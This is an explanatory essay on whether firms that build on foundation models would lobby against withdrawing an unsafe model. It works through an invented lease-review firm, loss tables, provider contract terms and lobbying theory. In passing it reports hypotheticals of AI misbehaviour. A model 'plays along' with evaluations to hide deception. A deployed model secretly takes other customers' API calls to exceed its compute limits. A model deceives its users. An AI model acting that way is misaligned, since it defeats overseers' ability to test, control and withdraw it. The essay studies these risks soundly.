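# Businesses built on foundation models as a constituency against withdrawing them

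## Businesses that build on foundation models, and the ways a model can be withdrawn

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which other firms build products. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and sell access to them. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A downstream business is a firm whose product or internal work runs on a model it did not develop. Some are start-ups whose only product depends on a model, and others are large companies that use one to answer customers' letters. In either case, part of the firm's work stops if the model is withdrawn. Providers and governments sometimes have reason to withdraw a model, the most serious being that it has proved unsafe after release. Whether downstream businesses would then oppose the withdrawal depends on what exactly they rely on and who is withdrawing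 it.

### How a downstream business uses a model

Redmarsh, an invented firm, has forty employees who review commercial leases for companies that rent shops and offices. A customer uploads a lease and an hour later gets back a list of clauses to refuse or renegotiate. Redmarsh has no AI model of its own. Its software sends requests to a provider's model and receives the answers through the provider's API (application programming interface).

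For each lease, Redmarsh's software extracts the text and builds a prompt, which is everything the model receives. The prompt contains standing instructions ("flag any clause that lets the landlord end the lease early"), the lease, and the format the answer should take. The software sends the prompt in a request that also names a particular model and includes a key identifying Redmarsh as a paying customer. The provider's computers run the model on the prompt, return the answer and bill Redmarsh by the amount of text. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, stay with the provider. If the provider has retired the model named in the request, the software gets an error instead of a review. On Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, that error is a 404, the code a web browser shows for a missing page.

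In a bare call, the model can draw only on the prompt and its training. Redmarsh therefore gives the model tools, which are descriptions of functions that Redmarsh's software can run, such as a search through its library of past leases. The model replies with a request to use the tool, the software runs the search and sends the result back in a new call, and the exchange repeats until the review is done.

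Redmarsh has also paid for fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, in this case a few thousand reviews by its lawyers. The result is a private variant that runs on the provider's machines and stops working when the base model is shut down. Under OpenAI's published terms, fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as their base model. OpenAI is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. Since May 2026, organizations that had never used it cannot start, and in January 2027 the remaining customers lose the ability to create new variants. A firm that loses a variant after that date cannot use the service to train a replacement on the successor model.

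The last step is an agent, a program in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Redmarsh's agent monitors a mailbox, opens each new lease, runs the review and drafts a reply to the landlord's lawyer. By this point the firm has stopped hiring paralegals and has promised its customers a one-hour turnaround, so losing the model would disrupt its staffing and contracts as well as its code.

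Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, Redmarsh is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system that it supplies to others. A company that only uses such a system in its own work is a "deployer". The term "downstream business" covers both.

### Layers of dependence

Redmarsh can depend on something as narrow as one model version. Its lawyers tuned their prompts to that version and know which clauses it tends to miss. The next version will answer the same prompts a little differently, so they have to test again. Firms cannot expect to rely on one version for long, because Anthropic tells its users that it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

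Dependence on one provider is broader and includes the fine-tuned variant, the provider's tool format, and the security review that Redmarsh's customers required before letting their leases go to the provider. Most of this survives a change of version, but moving to a rival puts all of it at risk.

A firm can also depend on frontier models as a class. Suppose Redmarsh has contracts with three providers and can switch between them in an afternoon, so it doesn't need any particular one. If only the best models read a 200-page lease accurately enough, it still needs at least one provider to sell a frontier model. A simpler product, such as one that sorts mail by subject, may work with an old, small model or with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent.

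Finally, Redmarsh may buy its model from a cloud company that resells it instead of from the provider, and the reseller can also end the supply on its own schedule. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers of Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models, that a model's dates there may differ from the developer's and that only the Bedrock dates count. A Bedrock customer could therefore keep a model for a while after the developer's own API had dropped it, or lose it earlier. For one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS instead passes on OpenAI's terms, including the exceptions for safety or compliance. Businesses that build on models also have customers who depend on them. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation platform, who chain apps together into "scenarios", that any scenario calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after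 that date. Redmarsh would have to send its own customers a similar notice if its reviews were about to stop.

### The kinds of withdrawal, and who can order them

Withdrawal means any step that makes a model unavailable to those who use it.

Retirement is a provider's scheduled removal of an old model, with notice and a named replacement, and the provider alone decides on it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available ones "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", so its customers have no promise of notice when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons.

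A cutoff is a provider's refusal to go on serving a particular customer or kind of customer, often because the customer has broken its usage rules. Google's standard approach to policy violations on the Gemini models or the coding tool Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable that service, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* Other customers keep the model. A cutoff would be an especially bad way for Redmarsh to lose it, because its competitors would go on reviewing leases as before.

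A suspension is the sudden removal of a model for all users, whether by the provider's choice or because of government action. The United States caused one in June 2026 through export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two of the company's models, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An order that covers only some users can therefore lead to a suspension for all of them if the provider does not separate the two groups.

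In the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Act allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model (the Act's near-equivalent of a foundation model), withdraw it or recall it. The Commission had said that its enforcement powers over these providers would begin on August 2, 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that they took effect then. To demand mitigation measures on grounds of systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation of the model that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, by contrast, the article's only express test is that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

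In practice, a request to withdraw a model would come late in the process. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. Even then, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting anything. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A request is also softer than an order, though the Commission can fine the same providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

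The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not models, and the terms fit models awkwardly. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes it back from those who already have it or disables it for them. For a model behind an API there is almost no difference, because a provider that stops answering requests does both at once. The power also covers only the Union, since "making available on the market" means supply there, so a company like Redmarsh in Ohio would keep its model unless the provider chose to pull it worldwide.

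An industry-wide pause is a halt that binds all leading providers at once. No single provider can order one, and Article 93 applies to an individual provider and its model. A pause would take legislation, a treaty or an agreement among the providers. The effect on Redmarsh would depend on the terms. It could keep using its current model under a ban on new releases, but a ban on serving frontier models would take away both its supplier and its fallbacks.

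### Why safety can require withdrawal

Providers test models before release, but the tests can miss things. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to dangers in models already on the market, gives several reasons. Testing methods are young, the range of uses is enormous, and some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users. A model disposed to deceive might work out that it is under evaluation and "play along" until the evaluation is over. Release also changes what a model can do, because users find ways to get more out of it by giving it tools or running it as an agent. Redmarsh's own engineering is a harmless example, turning a model that passed its tests by answering prompts into one that reads the mail and drafts letters to lawyers.

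In one of their hypothetical cases, a deployed model secretly uses other customers' API calls to get around the limits on its own computing power while pursuing a biology task. The developer notices only that customers are marking more answers as unsatisfactory. When the share passes 3 percent, an automatic rule shuts out all but a few essential users. Those users still get irrelevant answers to about 15 percent of their requests, so the security team shuts the model down for them as well, at five in the morning and without waking the chief executive. On learning that the model itself was the cause, the developer cancels further training runs on the model and declines to replace it with an older one until it knows whether the older ones have the same tendency.

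That last decision would hurt Redmarsh most, because it removes the named replacement that makes an ordinary retirement bearable. The developer then presses its rivals to agree to something close to an industry-wide pause. Until somebody has built a test for this behavior, nobody would release a new model trained with more than 70 percent of the faulty model's computing power, or give an existing model above that threshold access to the internet.

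Shutdown is the most extreme option. O'Brien and colleagues also list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and barring high-stakes uses, and they favor targeted steps partly because these do less damage downstream. Such steps work well when the developer can identify the problem users or outputs. They work less well against a model that hides what it is doing, because the developer does not know what to filter. None of these steps, including shutdown, works on an open-weight model, because the developer does not control the copies.

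Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. A provider that discovers deception in its model a year after release has to consider how withdrawing it would affect Redmarsh and every firm like it.

### Dependent firms as a constituency

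A constituency is a group that gains from a policy and can act on it. Redmarsh gains from a policy of keeping its model on sale, but it belongs to a constituency for that policy only if it can also defend it, for example through a trade association that lobbies legislators, a contract it can enforce, or enough spending to make the provider listen. A firm that moves to a rival without protest had a stake but did not use it politically. Its departure still has some effect, because a provider that expects to lose customers to competitors has a reason to hesitate before shutting a model down.

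A firm would defend what it depends on. If Redmarsh relied on one version of a model, it would want longer notice before that version was withdrawn. If it relied on one provider, it would want that provider left alone. If it had three interchangeable suppliers, it might accept the suspension of any one model but still fight an industry-wide pause. It could also benefit from policies other than continued supply. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites firms like Redmarsh to report model providers that breach the AI Act, including its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which gives such firms a formal way to act for safety.

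There are three positions on how these firms would behave. The first is that they will block withdrawal, because losing its model would hurt each firm directly, while the danger falls mostly on other people. The second is that they will switch to another model, or that providers and governments will overrule the ones that resist. The third is that they can come to support safety rules, because their business is at risk if a supplier's model turns out to be dangerous or suddenly becomes unavailable.

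Some of the disagreements are factual, about how many firms depend heavily on a provider, what it costs them to move, and whether firms that lost a model in the past lobbied or simply left. Others arise because people have different kinds of withdrawal in mind. A firm cut off by one provider can use a rival's model instead, but that doesn't help in an industry-wide pause. Whether the third position holds also depends on whether rules can make withdrawal predictable enough that a firm like Redmarsh would prefer to have the rules.

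## The case that dependent businesses will block withdrawal

Suppose Redmarsh's provider finds that the model Redmarsh uses to review leases sometimes deceives its users, and a government agency orders the provider to shut it down by Friday. Redmarsh has no settled opinion about deceptive models, but it has sixty leases in the queue, contracts that promise a one-hour turnaround, and a payroll due at the end of the month. The most pessimistic view is that Redmarsh and firms like it will fight the order and often win.

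According to this argument, firms spend money fitting their work to a particular model, and they would lose much of that investment and some revenue if the model were withdrawn. Each firm can estimate its loss roughly. Withdrawal would benefit the whole population by preventing an accident, but nobody knows how likely that accident was. The firms therefore organize while the public doesn't, and whoever has to decide hears mostly from the firms.

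Economists and political scientists developed this argument for factories, software and taxi apps, so its relevance to Redmarsh depends largely on how similar the cases are.

### What ties a firm to one model

An invention earns money only in combination with other things, such as factories, distributors and trained staff. *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) calls these complementary assets and sorts them into three groups by how closely they and the invention depend on each other. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention. In the second group, either the asset has to fit the invention or the invention has to fit the asset. In the third, each depends on the other, and neither is worth much alone.

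Redmarsh's office and sales team aren't specific to any model. Its prompts, its notes on which clauses the model tends to miss and its fine-tuned variant all depend on one model, which doesn't depend on them. Dependence is more likely to run both ways between a provider and a cloud company that supplies it with computing power and resells its models. The difference matters politically because one-way dependence leaves Redmarsh badly exposed and unable to threaten the provider, while the cloud company can make threats.

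Redmarsh's library of old leases is harder to classify. It would be just as useful with a rival provider's model, but of little use if no provider offered a good one.

Switching costs explain why a firm stays with a supplier it would rather leave. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes how incompatible products bind buyers to their early choices and give sellers power over them later. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with low entry prices and introductory offers. A provider that gives Redmarsh free credits in the first year may be trying to win a customer it can overcharge in the fourth. Farrell and Klemperer think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favor policies that encourage compatibility.

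They write about competition between sellers, but their reasoning also applies to withdrawal. A shutdown forces every customer to pay the switching cost at once. Once customers have switched, they have no reason to come back, so the provider loses the lock-in that made them profitable. Redmarsh and its provider may disagree over prices, but when an agency proposes to remove the model, both want to keep it available.

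### What the loss adds up to

A firm's loss from withdrawal has four parts:

Loss = migration cost + margin lost during migration + unrecoverable model-specific investment + lasting loss from a worse substitute

The margin is income minus the costs that stop when the work stops, such as model fees. The third part covers only what the firm will not rebuild. If Redmarsh fine-tunes a rival's model to replace its old variant, the training cost counts as migration, and including the old variant as well would count the same loss twice.

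A firm lobbies when

loss × chance of changing the outcome > cost of lobbying

The chance here is the amount by which the firm's own effort raises the model's odds of surviving. If the model has a 30 percent chance of surviving without Redmarsh's help and a 31 percent chance with it, the figure to use is one percentage point.

Here are two versions of the calculation for Redmarsh, with invented numbers. In one, the provider gives six months' notice before retiring the model and offers a successor. In the other, the agency's order takes effect on Friday and Redmarsh has to move to a rival provider.

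| | Retirement with notice | Suspension on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Migration cost | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Margin lost during migration | $0 | $300,000 |
| Unrecoverable model-specific investment | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Lasting loss from a worse substitute | $0 | $260,000 |
| Total loss | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance of success that would justify $40,000 of lobbying | 50% | 5% |

To migrate during the suspension, Redmarsh has to rewrite its prompts, rebuild its tools, test everything on old leases and take customers through another security review. It earns a margin of $100,000 a week and can't review leases for three weeks. Its fine-tuned variant cost $120,000 and had nine months left of an expected eighteen. The rival's model misses more clauses, so extra checking by lawyers costs $5,000 a week for a year.

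With notice, Redmarsh migrates while the old model is still running and uses the variant for another six months. Spending $40,000 on dues, a lawyer's letter and the founder's time would be justified only if it gave the firm an even chance of reversing the retirement. No firm of forty people has that chance, so Redmarsh migrates and complains. In the suspension, a 5 percent chance would justify the same spending. Most of the tenfold difference comes from the lack of warning and the worse substitute, and both vary a good deal from firm to firm. What real firms spend on moving between models needs to be measured, and if it is small, the rest of the argument is much weaker.

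### Why the public stays quiet

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group with a common interest often does nothing about it. If the group wins, every member benefits, including those who didn't help. One person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each leaves the work to others. Small groups have less trouble acting together, and so do groups in which one member has enough at stake to pay for the whole effort.

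Suppose 500 firms would each lose $800,000 in the suspension, or $400 million together. Suppose also that the model, if it stays on sale, has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to an accident costing $200 billion. The expected benefit of removing it is then $2 billion, five times what the firms lose. But that is only about six dollars for each of 340 million Americans, and few people would write to a senator over that amount.

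The benefit is also harder to see. Redmarsh can show a legislator its unreviewed leases and name the employees it might lay off, but nobody can point to an accident that withdrawal might have prevented. The 1 in 100 estimate would be disputed too, quite possibly among the provider's own engineers. If the chance of an accident were below 1 in 500, the firms in this example would lose more than the public gained, and they would be right to object. An official who hears their complaint can't easily tell whether the chance is that low.

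The best evidence that firms in this position lobby more comes from Norway. *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms* (Alt, Carlsen and colleagues, 1999) studied firms there in the 1980s, when an oil boom and earlier government decisions had made money available for subsidies. The paper expected firms whose assets were hard to use for anything else to lobby hardest, since they had the most to lose from moving into new activities. It measured how hard the assets were to reuse by how much a firm relied on research and development and how immobile its jobs were. The lobbying it examined was managers and workers approaching parliament or government together on the firm's behalf.

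Both indicators predicted these joint approaches, and firm size and export orientation didn't account for the result. The first indicator predicts that Redmarsh would lobby keenly, since most of what it owns came from its own development work. The second predicts that it would not, because its engineers could find other jobs within a month and so have less reason to go to the capital with their boss than workers who can't easily change jobs.

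### The free-rider objection

Redmarsh has Olson's problem too. If it spends $40,000 and saves the model, the other 499 firms, including its competitors, keep the model without contributing. And if its effort adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, the expected gain is $8,000. On these numbers, the effort isn't worth the money for Redmarsh or any firm of its size. A critic could say that the argument applies Olson's reasoning to the public but not to the firms.

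Part of the answer is that the firms differ in size. A hypothetical company, Harrow, sells accounting software to a hundred thousand offices and would lose $200 million if the model were withdrawn. If $2 million of lobbying raises the chance of keeping the model by more than one percentage point, Harrow will pay for it even if no other firm does. Redmarsh then benefits without contributing, so the free-rider problem determines who lobbies but doesn't prevent the lobbying. Nobody on the public's side has a personal stake that large. Olson also noticed that many lobbying groups began for other purposes. Members join for insurance, training or a trade journal, and the staff also lobby. If Redmarsh already belongs to such an association, it can make a phone call instead of spending $40,000.

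Some firms can also ask for something they don't have to share. The Norwegian firms wanted subsidies, which go to individual firms, so Alt and colleagues' finding doesn't show that firms overcome free riding. It does suggest that Redmarsh might ask for an exemption instead. In the hypothetical shutdown that O'Brien and colleagues described, the developer first cut off everyone except a few essential users. A place on that list would be worth more to Redmarsh than saving the model for everybody, because its competitors would lose their reviews while it kept its own. Each exemption would leave the faulty model running for some users.

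### How a provider can recruit its customers

The provider itself has the most to lose, and it knows how to reach every customer. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) studied how large technology companies turn this kind of position into political strength, which they call platform power. Unlike ordinary lobbying or a threat to move jobs elsewhere, this power comes from consumers who use the service every day and would be angry to lose it.

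When an American city proposed rules that Uber disliked, the ride-hailing company often added a tab to its app that let riders send the city government their disapproval at the push of a button. By 2017 its terms of service allowed it to use customer information to tell people about elections and ballots that affected the company. Olson expected large, scattered groups like these riders to do nothing, but Uber organized them and chose their message. According to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Google also used its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

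A model provider could do this more easily than Uber did, since its account records show which firms rely on the model and how heavily. It could email them all a drafted letter to their legislators on the morning of the order. If sending the letter takes the founder ten minutes, worth perhaps $50, a 1 in 16,000 chance of success would be enough to justify it, instead of 5 percent.

A campaign doesn't have to win outright. Amazon once paid for a California referendum against a law taxing online sales, and called it off when legislators agreed to delay collecting the tax for a year. A year's delay was a modest concession on a tax, but Anthropic's models usually last only about a year, so a provider that won the same delay could sell a dangerous model for about as long as it had planned to.

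Sometimes businesses don't have to campaign to prevent a withdrawal. Culpepper and Thelen argue that much of this power comes from politicians who expect public anger and leave the company alone. If they are right, free riding hardly matters, because an official can foresee the harm to 500 firms even if none of them writes a letter. This claim is very hard to check, because an agency that never orders a withdrawal may fear the customers' reaction or may simply think the model is safe.

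Culpepper and Thelen also describe how companies with this power lose:

- **Voters in the wrong place.** Uber's riders are mostly locals who vote for the city government. Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere, and many cities regulated it more strictly. If the European Commission asked a provider to withdraw a model from the Union, Redmarsh's complaints from Ohio would count for little in Brussels.
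- **Insulated regulators.** In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service, and the telecoms regulator ruled against it anyway.
- **Customers who start thinking as citizens.** Danish taxi companies drew attention to the possibility that Uber drivers were evading tax, which worried people about their welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos on the subject that drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million. The taxi companies were themselves a small group with a lot to gain, and a rival model provider would be in the same position if its competitor's model were at risk.

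Fear of a dangerous model is the kind of issue that could make people think as citizens. A provider will also recruit businesses only if it wants to keep the model. If it decides that the model is unsafe, as in the case that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, it won't send out drafted letters. The firms would then be arguing with the provider, and all except the Harrows, which can telephone its chief executive, would again face the collective action problem that Olson described. The case that businesses will block a withdrawal is therefore considerably stronger when a government orders the withdrawal against the provider's wishes.

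### Why each release may deepen the dependence

Redmarsh's first product only summarized leases, and paralegals checked the summaries. If the model had been withdrawn then, they would have read the leases themselves for a few weeks. Better models later made the one-hour review and the mailbox agent possible, and the firm gave up that fallback.

Suppose two releases from now the agent negotiates routine clauses by itself, and the weekly margin has doubled to $200,000. A sudden move takes four weeks and costs $800,000 in lost margin. Migration costs $300,000, the abandoned variant $100,000, and the worse substitute $10,000 a week for a year. The total is $1.72 million, so the chance of success needed to justify $40,000 of lobbying falls to a little over 2 percent.

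*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence over their own institutions, describes two pressures that would push firms along this path. Companies that keep strict human oversight become slower and more expensive than those that don't, so they lose customers. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop training for it, even before the AI can do it. The second pressure is worse for Redmarsh. After a few years it couldn't hire paralegals again in an emergency, because people would have stopped training for the job.

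*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organization can keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, while intervention becomes steadily harder because there is no workable alternative. The paper treats this as avoidable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching all make an interruption less disruptive.

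A better model might also make Redmarsh less dependent on its provider. It could rewrite the prompts for a rival's model and run the tests overnight, which would cut the migration cost. The fourth part of the loss also shrinks whenever rivals catch up. Each year, Redmarsh could easily come to depend less on its own provider and more on having some frontier model.

### The argument in writing on AI risk

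Kulveit and colleagues are the best-known source for the AI version of this argument, though they are not writing about the withdrawal of a particular model. They argue that companies which replace people with AI will have reason to influence governments and public opinion in favor of the change, and more money to do so as it continues. As a precedent, they cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its economic power to influence both. They add that any limit on AI means giving up some value, and that the more value is lost, the harder companies will try to get around the limit. By this reasoning, the most useful models would be the hardest to withdraw. These may well include the most dangerous models, if the same abilities make a model both useful and dangerous.

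The people in charge may also hesitate without any pressure from outside. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), they may recognize that a system should go offline but be unwilling to act because it brings in revenue or runs an essential service, or because powerful investors resist. Managers who have staked their reputations on an AI project are also slow to admit that it has a problem, according to the paper. At Redmarsh, this could be the founder who chose the provider. The founder may sincerely believe that the deception findings are exaggerated, which would make the founder's testimony more convincing.

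The most direct statement of this case from 2026 is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about catastrophic AI risk, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide to. He lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. One is that society comes to depend on AI, so the visible losses from restraint keep growing even if the danger outweighs them. Another is the political influence of AI companies, which he expects to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. He rates company influence as reversible and dependence as difficult to reverse, and lists each as making the other worse.

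Barnett would avoid the problem by leaving the firms alone. He has in mind a ban on training runs above a certain size that lets people go on using existing models, which reduces both the economic cost and the political difficulty. Redmarsh would lose nothing on the day such a ban began. But the plan depends on the models already in use not being catastrophically dangerous. If one of them were, Barnett says, governments would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, which is much harder. Redmarsh would have a reason to fight the withdrawal of a dangerous model already on sale, and a ban on new training doesn't cover that case.

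Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to this style of reasoning in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that reinforce one another but leave out those that resist, so that in their account society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. He accepts that lock-in is real, but he expects people to mobilize, others to mobilize against them, and events to change what both sides want.

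The objection also applies to the argument about Redmarsh, which assumes the public will stay passive. It probably will while the danger is only a number in a test report. After a well-known accident with victims, the benefit of removing the model would seem larger than six dollars per person, and a politician who had kept it on sale at Redmarsh's request would have to explain why. Firms that want to block a withdrawal would have to do it before such an accident.

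## The case that they will switch, or be overruled

Redmarsh's customers pay for lease reviews, and most of them have never asked which model reads the leases. If the provider withdrew that model and a rival's model did the work about as well, Redmarsh would change its software and test the results on old leases. On this view, downstream businesses want a capable model and don't much care which one, so if one were withdrawn they would switch to a competitor's rather than lobby legislators to keep it.

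A separate argument is that firms have little power to oppose a model's withdrawal if they can't easily switch providers. Their contracts give them almost nothing to enforce, and because they depend on the provider's goodwill, they have good reason not to make trouble.

The two arguments make opposite assumptions about switching. One assumes that firms can leave their provider quickly, and the other assumes that they fear it, which they wouldn't need to do if they could leave quickly. Both predict very little protest, though, and together they cover most firms.

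### Leaving instead of protesting

Lobbying takes months and may fail, while moving to a rival gets the reviews out this week. Moving also removes most of the reason to lobby. Redmarsh lost $800,000 in the Friday suspension, including $480,000 for migration and three weeks of missing reviews. Once the new system works, that $480,000 is gone even if the old model comes back. Its return would only save Redmarsh the extra checking the rival's model requires and restore the remaining use of its fine-tuned variant, and Redmarsh would have to pay to move back.

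A withdrawal that affects only one provider also divides the firms. If Redmarsh's main competitor uses a different provider's model, it gains customers while Redmarsh is down. Rival providers gain too, and they have their own lobbyists.

Developers who advise others to keep their software portable take a version of this view. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article about the code editor Cursor, which was about to lose its direct supply of OpenAI's models, recommends treating every provider's models as "replaceable execution engines". Prompts, tests and project files move fairly easily between providers, according to the article, but memory stored in a provider's account and automations built on one platform do not. Cursor could absorb the loss because OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its user traffic, by its co-founder's estimate, but the article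 warns that a smaller product could suffer much more. The article gives practical advice and makes no political prediction, and people tend to write such advice because many developers haven't followed it.

### Hold-up

The argument from power draws on a theory about what can happen after one party to a contract has made investments that are useful only with the other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, called the danger the appropriation of quasi-rents. A quasi-rent is what an asset earns beyond what it would earn in its next best use, and the other party appropriates it by worsening the terms once the money is spent. Economists now prefer the term hold-up, which Klein (1988) used in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*.

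Before Redmarsh signs with anyone, three providers compete for its business and none has any hold over it. Then it tunes its prompts to one provider's model, connects its tools and pays for a fine-tuned variant. If that provider now raises its price, leaving would cost Redmarsh $180,000 in migration and the $60,000 of use left in the variant. It will therefore pay up to $240,000 extra to stay, even if a rival offers an equally good model at the old price. (If the provider's model is also better than the rival's, the provider can charge for that as well. But it could have done so from the start, so that part isn't hold-up.)

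The worse terms could be a higher price, a lower limit on requests, or a replacement model that Redmarsh doesn't want. But a provider that sells at published prices can't easily raise them for Redmarsh alone, and a general increase would drive away new customers, who haven't invested anything yet.

Klein and colleagues discuss two protections for the buyer: merging with the supplier (vertical integration) or relying on an enforceable contract. Redmarsh can't buy a frontier AI company, and the closest it could come to owning its supply is running an open-weight model. Otherwise, its protection depends on the contract.

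### What the contracts allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, either side may end the agreement at any time without giving a reason, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve a customer. It may suspend access because of "a risk to or attack on any of the Services" or a breach of its rules, or if serving the customer would materially raise its costs. It accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

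Google (2021) goes further in its general terms for APIs, which also apply to Gemini models that developers buy through the Gemini API. Google may discontinue an API "for any reason and at any time without liability or other obligation to you". A firm that buys directly from Google Cloud has a different contract.

OpenAI bound itself more tightly in the services agreement it issued in May 2025, which gave it no general right to end the agreement without a reason. It could do so if the customer became insolvent, closed down or left a serious breach unrepaired for thirty days, or over a likely intellectual-property claim that it had no practicable way to resolve. It could also stop the service over unpaid fees. It could suspend service where the law required it, where the customer had broken the rules, or where this was "necessary to prevent or terminate a Security Emergency". If an update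 materially reduced what the service could do, the customer's remedy was to leave, and it had five business days after the notice to decide. An edition dated January 1, 2026 has since replaced that agreement. A machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the new edition's third ground for suspension as "necessity to prevent harm". If the summary is accurate, the new wording covers an unsafe model more clearly than the old wording did.

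The providers also restrict what customers may build. Anthropic's customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service", and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the Gemini API to "develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI's 2025 agreement similarly banned using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. These clauses make it harder for Redmarsh to escape hold-up by building its own model, since the obvious way to train one is on the provider's answers. Anthropic's wording covers products as well as models, so if Anthropic began selling a lease-review tool, Redmarsh would have to ask whether its own product had become a competing one. Google's customers also acknowledge that Google may compete with them.

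Suppose Redmarsh pays its provider $8,000 a month and loses $800,000 in a sudden shutdown. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, which account for most of the loss, and cap whatever remains at twelve months' fees, or $96,000. Google's cap is six months' fees, or $48,000. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, so 500 firms in Redmarsh's position would each have to bring a separate arbitration. Harrow, the accounting software company, could probably negotiate better terms, but even a negotiated contract can let the provider cancel. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership, and when SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would.

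Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, neither side may "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Read literally, this would stop Redmarsh from telling a newspaper that its business depends on an OpenAI model. OpenAI might never enforce the clause against a customer who complained, but a firm of forty people whose only alternative is a 30-day contract elsewhere may not want to take the risk. It is hard to measure how often this fear keeps firms from protesting, because contented firms also say nothing.

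All this applies most clearly when the provider itself wants to withdraw the model. If a government orders the withdrawal and the provider resists, a customer worried about its next contract has a reason to sign the letter, and the provider can give customers who support it permission to speak. But the contract still gives Redmarsh no way to keep the model, because Anthropic and OpenAI may stop service when the law requires it. Redmarsh would have to persuade the government to change its mind.

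### One model, one provider or all frontier models

Businesses can switch only if they have another model to use, so the argument from switching weakens as a withdrawal covers more models. The loss formula from the previous calculation shows by how much in these three cases, which all assume a withdrawal without notice and again use invented numbers.

If only one model is withdrawn, Redmarsh can move to another model from the same provider. Its tool connections and security approvals remain valid, so migration costs $60,000 and takes a week, during which the firm loses $100,000 in margin. It also loses its variant, because the base model is gone. The replacement is an older model, and the extra checking it needs costs $2,000 a week for a year.

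If the provider goes, the figures are those of the Friday suspension, when Redmarsh had to move to a rival.

In the third case, a government bans all leading providers from serving frontier models for a year. Redmarsh rebuilds its work around an older open-weight model and hires paralegals. It spends the same $180,000 and loses the same three weeks as in a move to a rival, but the slower service earns only a quarter of the old margin. The firm therefore loses another $75,000 a week for 52 weeks, through the rest of the year and some weeks beyond.

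| | One model removed | One provider gone | All frontier models paused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migration cost | $60,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Margin lost during migration | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Unrecoverable model-specific investment | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Lasting loss from a worse substitute | $104,000 | $260,000 | $3,900,000 |
| Total loss | $324,000 | $800,000 | $4,440,000 |
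| Total loss if rivals are easy substitutes | $142,000 | $142,000 | $4,440,000 |
| Chance of success that would justify $40,000 of lobbying, if rivals are easy substitutes | 28% | 28% | 0.9% |

In the last two rows, Redmarsh is better prepared. It already has contracts with three providers and has tested its prompts on all of their models, and the rivals' models are nearly as good. When it loses a model or a provider, it spends $10,000 on migration, misses one working day ($20,000), loses the variant ($60,000) and pays $1,000 a week for extra checking ($52,000). It would need a 28 percent chance of changing the outcome to justify spending $40,000 on lobbying, and no firm of its size has that.

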